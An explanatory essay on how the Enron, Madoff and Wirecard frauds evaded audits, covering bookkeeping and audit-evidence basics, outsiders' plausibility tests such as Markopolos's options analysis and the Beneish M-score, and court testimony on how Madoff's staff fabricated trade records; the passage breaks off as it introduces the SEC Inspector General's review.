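# Accounting Frauds That Complete Records Did Not Stop: Enron, Madoff and Wirecard

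## Records, audits and the three frauds in outline

Accounting fraud is the deliberate misstatement of a business's finances in its accounts. Three of the best-known cases are Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001; Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, a New York brokerage whose founder admitted in 2008 that he had been defrauding his investment clients; and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. All three had plenty of ledgers, contracts and statements, yet they misled auditors and regulators for years. Knowing how a business builds up its accounts, and what an outsider can and cannot learn from them, helps explain how this could happen.

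### One sale, from order to accounts

Suppose a small joinery sells twelve chairs to a café for €1,800. The café sends an order. The joinery delivers the chairs with a delivery note, which the café's manager signs, and then sends an invoice payable in thirty days. Accountants call these papers source documents. They are made at the time of the transaction and record its details. The joinery's bookkeeper uses them to enter the sale in the ledger, a book (nowadays a database) with a separate account for each kind of thing the business owns, owes, earns or spends.

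In double-entry bookkeeping every transaction goes into the ledger at least twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. The two words carry no praise or blame. A debit increases an asset or an expense, while a credit increases a debt, the owners' stake or income. If the chairs cost €1,100 to make, the sale leads to three pairs of entries:

| Event | Document behind it | Debit | Credit |
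|---|---|---|---|
| The café owes the price | Order, delivery note, invoice | Receivables €1,800 | Sales €1,800 |
| The chairs leave the storeroom | Stock sheet | Cost of sales €1,100 | Inventory €1,100 |
| The café pays | Bank statement | Bank €1,800 | Receivables €1,800 |

The debits come to €4,700 and so do the credits. Behind this lies an equation that must hold after every entry:

assets = liabilities + owners' equity

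When the joinery delivers the chairs, it gives up stock worth €1,100 and gains a claim on the café worth €1,800. Its assets and its owners' equity both rise by €700, which is the profit. When the café pays, cash replaces the claim and the totals don't change.

At the end of the year the bookkeeper adds up each account. The €1,800 becomes part of the revenue line in the income statement, and the cash becomes part of the bank line in the balance sheet. A patient reader can still trace the amount from the revenue line to the sales account, then to the single entry, and then to the invoice, the delivery note and the order. This chain is called the audit trail, and it can be followed in either direction.

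Checking that debits equal credits is a good way to catch slips, such as an amount typed as 1,800 on one side and 8,100 on the other. But it tests only the arithmetic, so the books of a café that doesn't exist can balance too.

### Existence and completeness

A company that publishes accounts makes several claims at once, and auditors test them separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, lists five in PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. One is existence or occurrence: the assets are really there, and the recorded transactions really took place. Another is completeness: the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. (The others concern the amounts, who holds the rights and owes the debts, and whether the accounts classify and describe things properly.)

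Completeness is easy to confuse with existence, which means that everything in the books happened. Complete records include everything that happened, but they can also include things that did not. If the joinery's owner sells a table for cash and pockets the money without recording the sale, his ledger is incomplete, even though every entry in it may be true. If he enters a sale that he made up, the ledger contains a false entry but may still be complete.

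Auditors look for the two faults by following the audit trail in opposite directions. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* distinguishes vouching, which goes backward from an entry to the document behind it to test existence, from tracing, which goes forward from a document to the entry to test completeness. An auditor who starts from the ledger will miss the table, because it has no entry, and one who starts from the delivery notes will miss an invented entry that has no delivery note.

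Both procedures rely on the documents being genuine. Suppose the owner wants to make the year's sales look better so that he can get a loan. He types an order from a second café, which does not exist, forges a signature on a delivery note, prints an invoice with the next number in the sequence and makes the same three pairs of entries as before. He also fakes a receipt and a bank statement showing a payment of €1,800.

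An auditor who vouches this sale finds an invoice behind the entry, a delivery note behind the invoice and an order behind that, all with matching dates and amounts. Tracing forward from the order leads to the entry, and the sums are right. The owner has an answer ready if the auditor asks about the sale, which is one reason why, under the PCAOB standard, answers from a company's own staff can never be sufficient evidence by themselves. The false file may even be neater than the true one, because no real customer has queried the price or returned a wobbly chair.

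The invention leaves twelve chairs in the storeroom that the ledger no longer shows, and €1,800 in the ledger that the bank does not hold. The owner can hide the first discrepancy himself by moving the chairs or inventing a few more costs. He can also forge a bank statement, but he cannot change the bank's own books or what the bank would answer if the auditor wrote to it.

Much of auditing therefore rests on a distinction between internal and external evidence. Internal evidence consists of records that the party under examination made or passed on. External evidence comes directly to the auditor from an independent party. A bank statement that the joinery's owner hands to the auditor is internal evidence, even if it carries the bank's letterhead. A reply that the bank sends straight to the auditor is an external confirmation.

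The PCAOB ranks evidence along similar lines. Information is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable, independent source rather than from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. If a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor should find out how the company received and handled it, and either test whether anyone there changed it or test the controls meant to prevent changes. Under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If the joinery's owner wrote and printed forty invoices, they are not much better evidence than one, and checking all of them rather than a sample does not help either.

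The standard also does not require auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries. They must investigate further when something suggests that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them. This seems reasonable, since most documents are genuine and treating each one as a suspected forgery would be impractical. But it gives a competent forger an advantage, because a good forgery gives the auditor no reason to investigate.

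### What an audit promises

In an annual audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. Management remains responsible for the statements. PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement, meaning one large or important enough to matter to someone relying on them. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. An older standard, PCAOB's *AS 1001*, attributes this limit to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud.

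People sometimes take this to mean that fraud is not the auditor's business. That is wrong. The duty covers misstatement through fraud as much as through error, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of securities markets, reminded the profession in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. The auditor must also work with professional scepticism, which for the PCAOB includes assuming neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and not settling for evidence that is less than persuasive. (These texts did not govern the audits of the three companies. The two current standards are later than Enron and Madoff, and Wirecard was a German company outside the PCAOB's rules. They serve here as a statement of what auditors now expect of each other.)

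A forensic investigation starts when somebody already suspects wrongdoing. The accountant collects and interprets evidence about that suspicion, tracing transactions to their origin to a standard fit for court. American accountants who do this work follow the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Statement on Standards for Forensic Services* (2025), which has been in force since January 2020. Under its terms, which SEAK's *New Forensic Accounting Standards Adopted* reproduces, a job is forensic because of its purpose, not its technique, so the same analysis of the same data may fall under the standard in one engagement and outside it in another.

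An annual auditor checks whether the accounts as a whole are fair, usually by testing a selection of items, while a forensic accountant investigates what happened to particular money. The forensic accountant may spend months on a payment that an annual auditor would rightly pass over as too small to matter. Under the American standard, the forensic accountant may give an opinion on whether the evidence is consistent with elements of fraud, but may not declare that fraud occurred. The judge, jury or other body that decides the facts makes that decision.

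### The three cases

**Enron.** Kenneth Lay formed Enron in 1985 by merging two natural gas pipeline companies, and it grew into a trader of energy contracts. Its reported revenue rose from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.7 billion in 2000, partly because it counted the full value of its trades as revenue, while other trading firms counted only their fee. Enron also booked expected profits from long-term contracts well before any money arrived, and it kept debts off its balance sheet by using hundreds of special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for narrow purposes. Its accounts therefore overstated its profits and understated its debts. The shares reached $90.75 in August 2000 but were worth less than a dollar by the end of November 2001. On 2 December, Enron filed for bankruptcy with $63.4 billion in assets, then the largest corporate bankruptcy in American history.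 A jury convicted Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive. Skilling went to prison, but Lay died before sentencing. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost most of its clients after it was convicted for destroying documents, and it had ceased to operate by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict.

**Madoff.** Bernard Madoff founded his firm in 1960 and built a large, legitimate share-trading business. He also managed money for private clients, charities and funds, but this was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Clients received statements of trades that nobody had made. It is still disputed when the scheme began. Madoff dated it to the early 1990s, federal investigators thought it might go back to the 1970s, and the lead investigator for the trustee who wound up the firm believed that the investment business had been fraudulent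 from the start. Federal agents arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008, after his sons alerted the authorities. At the end of November, the accounts of his roughly 4,800 clients had shown a total of $64.8 billion, much of it invented profit. He pleaded guilty to eleven federal crimes in March 2009, was sentenced to 150 years that June and died in prison in 2021.

Wirecard, founded in 1999 and based near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported revenue and nearly all its reported profit came from third-party acquiring. Wirecard claimed that partner firms processed payments for merchants it had referred and shared the fees with it. A trustee supposedly held the profits for Wirecard in accounts in Asia. On 18 June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from those accounts,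 and a week later it filed for insolvency. According to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, all the accounts' financial papers turned out to be forgeries, and some 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. Prosecutors put the damage from the fraud much lower, at €3 billion. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. He denies any part in the fraud and maintains that the partner business was real and that others diverted its proceeds. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that this business existed. One co-defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, has largely confirmed the charges. In early December 2026 the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though Rhein-Zeitung's *Mammutprozess* notes that the date might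 slip.

The records of Madoff's investment business were fabrications, and reading them more closely could at best have exposed a clumsy one. At Wirecard, the central failure was in verification. The company's papers recorded money at named banks, and someone could have asked those banks about it, but its auditor, EY, did not establish that the cash existed.

To illustrate Enron, suppose instead that the joinery delivers the chairs to a real café and receives a real €1,800, but has privately promised to buy them back in six months for €1,900. The order is genuine, and the bank will confirm the payment to anyone who asks. But the joinery has in effect borrowed €1,800 with the chairs as security, so its accounts should show a debt instead of a profit. Much of what misled people about Enron was similar. The transactions took place, but the problem was what they amounted to, and too few people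 with access to the documents worked that out.

The three cases overlap. Wirecard's trust account papers were as false as Madoff's statements, and Madoff's statements went unchallenged for so long because few people compared them with anyone else's records. Both firms also did real business alongside the invented business, so a visitor could have watched genuine transactions going through. Some of Enron's deals may have involved missing records as well as misread ones. Prosecutors alleged that Enron had given the bank Merrill Lynch an unwritten promise to take back some Nigerian power barges that Enron had booked as sold. Such a promise would have left the file incomplete even if every document in it was genuine. An appeals court later overturned the bankers' fraud convictions.

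## Testing whether reported results are possible

If the joinery's accounts showed that its two workers had made and sold 4,000 chairs in a month, a reader could doubt it without opening the ledger. Two people can't make that many chairs, and the work would have used all the timber in the district's yards. An outsider can test any reported result this way by assuming it is true, working out what else would then have to be true, and checking whether it is. This takes no access to the books and no help from the company. The test can mislead, though, because the joinery may have an honest explanation, such as having bought the chairs from a factory and resold them.

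Outsiders ran checks of this kind on Madoff, Enron and Wirecard before each of them collapsed, in Madoff's case more than eight years before.

### Madoff's split-strike conversion

Madoff told investors that he earned their returns with a "split-strike conversion". He claimed to buy shares in 30 to 35 large American companies, chosen to track the S&P 100, an index of 100 such companies, and to trade two kinds of option on the index. A put option pays its owner when the index falls below a set level, the strike price, so buying one works like insurance. A call option pays its owner when the index rises above the strike price. Madoff said that he bought puts and sold calls, and selling a call meant collecting a fee now but giving up any large gain later. An SEC official explained to the U.S. House of Representatives (2009) that this combination, called a collar, limits both the loss and the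 gain.

Suppose an investor puts $100 into the shares, buys a put with a strike price 3% below the current index and sells a call with a strike price 3% above it. For simplicity, suppose also that the shares follow the index exactly and that the fee for the call pays for the put.

| Index over the month | Shares | Put | Call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | −$10 | +$7 | $0 | −$3 |
| Falls 2% | −$2 | $0 | $0 | −$2 |
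| Rises 2% | +$2 | $0 | $0 | +$2 |
| Rises 10% | +$10 | $0 | −$7 | +$3 |

The investor never loses more than $3, but she does lose money whenever the market falls.

The strategy shouldn't earn very much either. If both options had a strike price equal to the current index, the options would cancel every gain or loss on the shares, and the investor would end the month with $100 whatever happened. A position without risk can't pay much more than Treasury bills, the American government's short-term debt, because traders would buy it until the extra return disappeared. Using two different strike prices adds some risk and, with it, some extra return.

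Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager at an options firm in Boston, knew this kind of strategy because he had run a similar one. In late 1999 his employer asked him to copy Madoff's so that the firm could compete for the same clients. By his own account in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document and had what he considered a mathematical proof in less than four hours.

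Markopolos argued that the strategy as described could not beat Treasury bills after fees and expenses. The finance professor Jayanth Varma calls this argument "absolutely correct" and says every course on derivatives teaches it. It may be a little too strong for a rising market, in which a collar with widely spaced strike prices can do better than bills. Markopolos's own product had earned about two-thirds of the market's return. But Treasury bills were paying 5.80% when he wrote, and Madoff was reporting an average of 15.62% a year.

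Markopolos took an eight-page analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and sent the files again the following March. Most of the figures below come from that second version, which is in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). His better-known 2005 letter, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", built on the same two main objections. It listed about thirty warning signs, including the volume of options and the consistency of the returns, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*.

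### Were there enough options?

Madoff's marketing material stated that the calls he sold and the puts he bought each covered the full value of the shares. If so, his options had to exist somewhere. The Chicago Board Options Exchange published the number of S&P 100 contracts outstanding, and Markopolos looked it up in the newspaper. At the close on 2 May 2000 there were 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts. Each contract covered shares worth $100 times the index, which stood at 776.75:

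calls: 102,745 × $100 × 776.75 ≈ $8.0 billion

puts: 122,731 × $100 × 776.75 ≈ $9.5 billion

He estimated that Madoff was managing $3 billion to $7 billion, or more, in this way. At $3 billion, Madoff's positions would have made up 38% of all outstanding calls and 31% of all outstanding puts. At $7 billion, they would have made up 88% of the calls and 73% of the puts.

Markopolos summed this up as "not enough options exist", though on these figures there were enough if almost nobody else bought any. He argued more carefully that no firm could hold even a third of such a market without other traders noticing and moving prices against it. He added that Madoff would have needed still more contracts if he was constantly adjusting the options to offset movements in the shares, as Markopolos inferred from the returns.

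As estimates of Madoff's funds grew, the literal claim also came true. In an email of March 2001, Markopolos passed on an estimate of over $12 billion. In his 2005 letter, quoted in *Mr Madoff and his Ponzi fund*, he put the figure at $20 billion to perhaps $50 billion. By December 2008 the market had shrunk, and all the S&P 100 options outstanding could protect only $3.25 billion of shares, according to a calculation from Bloomberg data in a news report reposted by Beritabiz (2008). Madoff's client accounts then showed $64.8 billion, about twenty times as much.

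Madoff's trades could have been missing from the exchange's figures because large investors can also buy options privately from banks. Markopolos answered in the 2005 letter that trades on this scale would have broken the limits that banks set on their dealings with any one firm, which Varma also reports. Also, a bank that sold Madoff billions of dollars' worth of protection would have wanted protection of its own and would probably have bought some of it on the exchange.

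In May 2003, according to Hedgeweek, a hedge fund manager told the SEC that Madoff claimed to trade $8 billion to $10 billion in options. The manager and his partner had checked with some of the largest brokers, who had not seen that volume in the market.

### Returns that were too smooth

Markopolos's second objection used only the monthly returns. From January 1993 to March 2000, Madoff reported losses in three of 87 months. The S&P 500 index of large American companies, which Markopolos used to measure the wider market, fell in 26 of those months (28, according to his 2009 testimony). Madoff therefore reported no loss in at least 23 months when the market fell, although a collar loses money in such months. Dividends and fees from the calls might have turned some small losses into small gains, but they could hardly have done so 23 times.

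The market's worst months are the best test of Madoff's reported returns. In August 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debts, the S&P 500 fell 14.58%. An investor with the collar in the example would have lost 3%, but Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. In January 2000 the index fell 5.09% and he reported a gain of 2.72%.

Markopolos also compared Madoff's annual returns with those of Gateway, the only publicly traded fund he knew of that used options in a similar way:

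| Year | Madoff | Gateway | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 14.55% | 7.40% | 10.06% |
| 1994 | 13.12% | 5.57% | 1.33% |
| 1995 | 16.68% | 11.04% | 37.62% |
| 1996 | 15.96% | 10.83% | 22.96% |
| 1997 | 16.52% | 12.04% | 33.38% |
| 1998 | 15.83% | 12.26% | 28.58% |
| 1999 | 16.69% | 12.97% | 21.04% |
| Annualised | 15.62% | 10.27% | 19.58% |

Madoff's returns stand out here because they varied so little. His best and worst years were less than four percentage points apart, while the index's annual returns ranged from 1% to 38%. His average doesn't look absurd, since an investor would have done better with the index.

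Correlation measures how closely two series move together, where 1 means perfectly in step and 0 means no relation. For a collar on large American shares, Markopolos expected a correlation with the S&P 500 of about 0.5, though he would have accepted 0.3 to 0.6. Madoff's marketing document gave a figure of 0.06. If that was right, the returns were not coming from the shares. They could not have come from the options either if the options did not exist. Dividends on the index were only 0.94% a year, and Markopolos asked the SEC where the other 14 or so percentage points of annual return came from.

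One of Markopolos's other arguments was sound. A portfolio of about 33 shares should sometimes have lost roughly 3% at once when a single company failed, and a put on the whole index would not have covered that loss. A weaker argument concerned a chart of Madoff's cumulative performance, which rose in almost a straight line. Markopolos called the chart misleading because money that compounds at 15.6% a year should produce a curve that gets steeper, but the same growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, which many financial charts use.

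Investors had their own explanations for the smoothness of Madoff's returns. One told Markopolos that Madoff had sold everything in July 1998 and again in December 1999, just before the market fell. Others believed that he covered their losses in bad months out of his own pocket. The first explanation would account for the August figure only if Madoff knew in advance when markets would fall. If the second were true, the reported returns were not investment returns. Forray later analysed the reported figures statistically in *The Rat Without a Tail* and found them "next to impossible".

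### Enron's profits and its cash

Outsiders had more information to check at Enron because it had to publish accounts. It had real customers and pipelines, so nobody could show that its trades had never happened. Sceptics instead asked whether a company as profitable as Enron claimed to be would have so little cash.

In September 2000 the reporter Jonathan Weil published "Energy Traders Cite Gains, But Some Math Is Missing" in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. He pointed out that much of the profit at Enron and similar companies consisted of unrealised gains, which were earnings they expected from long-term contracts and had booked in advance. Accounting rules allowed this, but the profit depended on forecasts of energy prices that readers of the accounts could not check. Weil found that Enron would have reported a loss for the second quarter of 2000 without its unrealised gains.

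The article reached Jim Chanos, a short seller who ran the investment firm Kynikos Associates. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Chanos used Enron's 1999 annual report to calculate its return on capital, which is profit as a percentage of the money that lenders and shareholders have put into a business. He told Congress in 2002 that it came to about 7% before tax. He thought the money probably cost Enron closer to 9%, counting both interest and the return that shareholders could expect elsewhere for the same risk. A company in that position loses about two cents a year on each dollar it uses, so expanding increases the loss. Chanos began selling Enron's shares short in November 2000.

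Bethany McLean took up the question in a March 2001 *Fortune* article, "Is Enron Overpriced?" Enron's shares cost about 55 times its yearly earnings per share, and she could not get a clear answer about how the company made its money. Its operations had brought in only about $100 million in cash in the first nine months of 2000.

None of the three accused Enron of fraud. Their findings would also fit an honest company with optimistic forecasts and an inflated share price. They had not uncovered the role of the special purpose entities in the accounts this way, but investors didn't need to know about it to have enough reason to avoid a company whose profits weren't turning into cash.

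### The Beneish M-score

Weil, Chanos and McLean each relied on judgement. Messod Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, based a formula on some of the same suspicions and published it in "The Detection of Earnings Manipulation" in 1999. The formula, known as the M-score, combines eight figures from a company's accounts, most of which compare one year with the year before. Beneish set the weights by comparing companies known to have manipulated their earnings with others not known to have done so.

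| Input | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Growth in unpaid customer bills relative to sales | 0.920 |
| GMI | Fall in gross margin, the share of sales left after direct costs | 0.528 |
| AQI | Growth in the share of assets that are hard to value | 0.404 |
| SGI | Growth in sales | 0.892 |
| DEPI | Slowdown in the rate at which the company writes down its equipment | 0.115 |
| SGAI | Growth in selling and office costs relative to sales | −0.172 |
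| TATA | Profit that has not arrived as cash, as a share of total assets | 4.679 |
| LVGI | Growth in debt relative to assets | −0.327 |

The score is the weighted sum of the inputs, minus 4.84. Every input except TATA equals 1 when nothing has changed since the previous year, so a company with no changes, whose profits have all arrived as cash, scores −2.48. A score above −1.78, Beneish's usual threshold, marks a company as a possible manipulator. He chose that threshold by assuming that missing a manipulator costs an investor 20 to 30 times as much as wrongly suspecting an honest company.

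If sales grow by 40%, SGI rises to 1.4, which adds 0.36 to the score. If customers' unpaid bills also rise from 10% of the year's sales to 15%, DSRI rises to 1.5, which adds another 0.46. The total is then −1.66, above the threshold. A company inventing sales to customers who never pay would look like this, but so would an honest company that was growing quickly and giving new customers longer to pay.

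In the spring of 1998, business students at Cornell University applied Beneish's model to Enron for a course project. They warned that the company might be manipulating its earnings and recommended selling the shares, while Wall Street analysts were still recommending them. The shares then cost about $48, or $24 after adjusting for a later split. Over the next two years they almost quadrupled. Anyone who sold Enron short on the students' advice would have faced enormous losses long before the company failed.

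Beneish also published the model's error rates. He tested it on companies that he had not used to set the weights. With the threshold at −1.78, it flagged about half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged about 7% of the other companies. At other thresholds, it flagged between 37% and 56% of the manipulators and between 3.5% and 9.1% of the others.

When fraud is rare, a model that wrongly flags 7% of honest companies will flag mostly honest ones. If 10 out of 1,000 companies are manipulating their accounts, the model finds 5 of them and also flags about 70 of the 990 honest ones. Only about one in fifteen of the 75 or so flagged companies is a manipulator. The list is still useful for choosing which companies to examine more closely, but it would be unfair to call any of them a fraud on this basis.

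The formula also depends on the company's own figures. If a forger invents sales and a bank balance to match, unpaid bills do not pile up and the profit seems to have arrived as cash. Two of the formula's most useful inputs then look normal.

### Wirecard's margin

Wirecard claimed that combination of profits and cash, and a simpler test suited its case. In 2019 the *Financial Times* published figures from internal spreadsheets on the third-party acquiring business that Wirecard claimed to run through partner firms. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) quotes these figures.

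In 2016 Wirecard handled €62 billion of payments. One partner in Dubai accounted for €4.2 billion of this, and on paper that business brought Wirecard €265 million in revenue and €173 million in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. (This measure, known as EBITDA, leaves out financing costs, tax and the gradual writing-down of assets.) The margin on the partner's payments was therefore:

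€173 million ÷ €4,200 million ≈ 4.1%

The spreadsheets put the earnings from this partner and two others together at €290 million, or 95% of the group's total, which implies a total of about €305 million. Taking away the Dubai partner leaves €132 million, earned on the other €57.8 billion of payments:

€132 million ÷ €57,800 million ≈ 0.23%

Wirecard claimed to earn about €4.10 on every €100 that passed through a little-known firm in Dubai, about eighteen times the 23 cents it claimed to earn on every €100 of everything else. Without the three partners, the group would have earned only about €15 million.

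Margins can differ for honest reasons. A gambling site pays more than a supermarket to accept cards, because more of its customers dispute their payments and fewer processors want the business. But an eighteenfold difference is very large, and there should be merchants willing to pay for it. According to the documents, 34 key clients sent about €350 million a month through the Dubai partner, an average of about €10 million each. Businesses of that size should be easy to find, and the *Financial Times* tried to contact them.

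An ordinary shareholder could not have done this calculation, because Wirecard did not publish the split between the partners and the rest. Its average margin over all payments was about 0.5%, which gives no hint of the problem that the split revealed.

### From suspicion to proof

Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. The implausible margin had been public for almost a year by then. It was a good reason to demand evidence about the revenues, but it did not provide that evidence.

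How much this matters depends on the decision being made. An investor who finds a fund's results impossible to explain can decline to invest without further proof. A short seller can act on a strong suspicion if he can afford to be wrong or early. A regulator who wants to close a business, or a prosecutor who wants to convict its owner, has to establish what happened.

Even Markopolos, who was sure in 2000 that Madoff was lying about the strategy, could not tell whether the lie hid a Ponzi scheme or front-running. In front-running, a broker who knows that a customer is about to buy shares buys some for himself first and profits when the customer's order pushes up the price. Madoff's brokerage handled a large flow of customers' orders, and Markopolos calculated that knowing about them one to fifteen minutes ahead could be worth 3 to 12 cents a share. Given the amount he then believed Madoff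 was managing, that was enough for returns of 30% to 60%.

If Madoff was front-running, the returns were real and only the explanation was false. Markopolos came to think a Ponzi scheme more likely as his estimates of the fund's size grew, because the brokerage's customers would have noticed front-running on that scale. When he sent the SEC a revised version of his letter on 7 November 2005, he still allowed "a slight chance" in his covering email that the returns were real (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*). The SEC had the power to settle the question by checking other firms' records for the thousands of genuine trades that front-running, but not a Ponzi scheme, would have left. It later closed its investigation without finding the fraud.

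## Comparing Madoff's claimed trades with outside records

Madoff's firm sometimes bought real Treasury bills. Frank DiPascali, who looked after the split-strike accounts, bought them by telephone. He told a broker how much he wanted to spend, and the broker called back with the amount and the price. When he needed a Treasury bill for a client's statement, DiPascali looked up what one had cost on the date he wanted, wrote a ticket and entered it into the firm's computer, without calling a broker or buying a bill.

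He described both procedures to a Manhattan jury in December 2013 (*United States of America v. Daniel Bonventre*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2013). Madoff's firm produced the only records of an invented bill, while a broker who sold the firm a real one had his own record of the sale. Anyone who wanted to tell the two apart therefore had to check records from outside the firm.

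### How the firm made its records

Five former employees were on trial. Annette Bongiorno and Joann Crupi had managed client accounts, Daniel Bonventre had run the back office, and Jerome O'Hara and George Perez had written software. They said that Madoff had deceived them too, but the jury convicted all five in March 2014. DiPascali, who testified for the prosecution, had pleaded guilty to ten felonies in 2009, telling the court "It was all fake. It was all fictitious", as Courthouse News reported. He hoped for a "substantial" cut in his sentence, according to Financial Advisor's *Madoff's Ex-Finance Chief Testifies Fake Trading Was Obvious*, so his testimony about his colleagues needs some caution. His account of how the papers were made is easier to trust, because the prosecutors showed the jury many of them.

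The firm's real share trading ran on an IBM computer that staff called "House 5". A second machine of the same type, "House 17", used historical prices to produce confirmations for the investment clients, according to American Banker's *The IT Secrets from the Liar's Lair*.

Madoff's firm started with the profit and then chose trades to match it. Madoff promised some clients a rate of return and passed the figure to DiPascali. Bongiorno would ask DiPascali which shares had gone up or down that month, and he would look at how prices had already moved. Semone Anderson, a researcher at the firm, testified that she had looked up old trading data for backdated trades without knowing what it was for.

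A desk-calendar page for 27 December 1999 survived at the firm. On it, Crupi had noted a Treasury bill dated 13 December and a sale to cover a withdrawal on 15 December. The client's statement for that month showed a Treasury bill entry on the 13th and a $3 million withdrawal on the 15th. A client reading the statement in January would have had no reason to think that the instructions were written after the listed trade dates.

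The firm picked its trades afterwards, so it had to avoid making them look perfect. Madoff told DiPascali never to give Bongiorno a "story stock", meaning a share that had jumped on news such as a takeover. If a bid lifted a share from $13 to $21 overnight, a client who appeared to have bought it the day before might face an insider trading inquiry. David Kugel, a trader who supplied false data for client accounts, testified that Madoff let him put backdated trades into his own account as a bonus. The trades only had to avoid looking "ridiculous", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Madoff Urged Realistic Backdated Trades Jury Told*.

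DiPascali made fine adjustments between Christmas and New Year, when he could see where each account would finish. Suppose Madoff had promised a client 17% on $1 million, and the invented trades so far showed a profit of $162,000. DiPascali would add a fake purchase and sale of index options, priced to show the missing $8,000 as profit. If Madoff also owed the client a commission for bringing in other investors, DiPascali added it the same way, with the added benefit that option profits were taxed less than commissions. He did this for 14 or 15 years and kept his lists in a desk drawer.

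The fabricated trades could also show losses. According to DiPascali, Crupi wanted a loss in 2002 to offset gains she had made elsewhere. She left him a note asking for $5,000 but then changed her mind about the amount. Her December statement showed index options sold for about $9,000 and bought for about $24,000, a loss of $15,000, though she had lost no money.

The firm kept old versions of its confirmation slips so that staff could print trades backdated by several years on the right form. The prosecutor showed the jury two slips for Bonventre's account, one dated January 1990 and the other September 2002. The 1990 slip had a telex number and lacked the letters "LLC", which the firm added to its name in the early 2000s. But both slips carried the same account number, a mixture of letters and digits, and DiPascali thought that the firm had used only digits in 1990. A forensic accountant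 might have noticed this by comparing the slip with a few genuine ones from that year, which a client who received a single slip could not do.

In at least one case the firm replaced one statement of fictitious investments with another. The July 2002 statement for a pension plan showed about $50 million in Treasury bills and hundreds of millions of dollars in shares. Madoff wanted the account to look safer in case of an audit under federal pension law, so Bongiorno, Crupi and DiPascali produced a second statement with the same date and account number. It listed no shares and several hundred million dollars in Treasury securities.

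### Records for examiners and auditors

Clients saw only confirmations and statements, but regulators and auditors could ask for more. A broker keeps a blotter, a daily list of its trades, and a stock record, which shows who owns each share it holds and where the share is. With the jury out of the room, a prosecutor told the judge that Madoff's firm had maintained false versions of both in case somebody asked for them. The prosecutor said that staff rewrote them to fit a different story when SEC examiners came, then changed them back for the next visit. These statements were the prosecution's argument, not evidence.

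DiPascali told the FBI that he made the blotters more convincing by gathering a list of the firms that Madoff's brokerage really traded with. O'Hara and Perez could then fill in the blotters from the list without matching the details of each real trade. Treasury & Risk's *CFO Tells How He Helped Madoff* (2012) quotes the FBI's notes of this account. At the trial, an IBM technician, Richard Dietrich, went through the programmers' code. Finextra's *Madoff programmers generated thousands of random trade documents to dupe auditors* reports that he found the programs made up transaction numbers and time stamps, and assigned international banks at random as the other side of trades.

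The same programs also printed fake statements from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers and banks. These were the most useful forgeries, because an examiner who accepted a copy from Madoff's staff would have wrongly thought he had obtained a record from outside the firm.

DiPascali testified that an auditor from KPMG once asked for a report that Madoff's staff had not yet forged. They produced it while the auditor waited, cooled the paper in a refrigerator because it was still warm from the printer, and then threw it around the room to make it look worn. IOL's *Fake trades, a fridge used in Madoff fraud* and Carrier Management (2013) both describe the episode.

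Madoff also used some real transactions in the deception. He moved money between his London and New York offices so that the firm seemed to be earning commissions on share trades, according to *Madoff aide reveals secrets behind fraud* in Maclean's. A bank would have confirmed those transfers, but not the reason for them.

### What a real trade leaves behind

Suppose a broker buys 10,000 Oracle shares for a client from another broker. The purchase leaves entries in several places that neither the client nor the broker controls. In 2005, the main ones were these:

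| Record | Who kept it | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Nasdaq, for the brokers' regulator NASD | Trades that brokers reported to the market |
| OATS | NASD | The history of customers' orders in Nasdaq-listed shares |
| Cleared trades | National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) | Trades between brokers that it settled |
| Holdings | DTC | How many shares each firm held on a given day |

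(NASD, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is now called FINRA.)

The broker reports the trade through ACT. The clearing corporation stands between the two brokers and works out what each must deliver or pay. Three business days after the trade, as the rules then required, the depository moves 10,000 shares from the seller's account to the buyer's. If the client keeps the shares, they stay in that account, under the name of the broker that holds them for the client.

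An invented purchase does not appear in any of these records. To put one there, Madoff would have had to report a trade that no other broker recognised and then find real shares to hold.

### The test with fourteen shares

In 2009 the SEC's Inspector General hired FTI Consulting to find out what the agency's examiners would have discovered if they had asked for this information. The results are in the Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), also known as Report 468.

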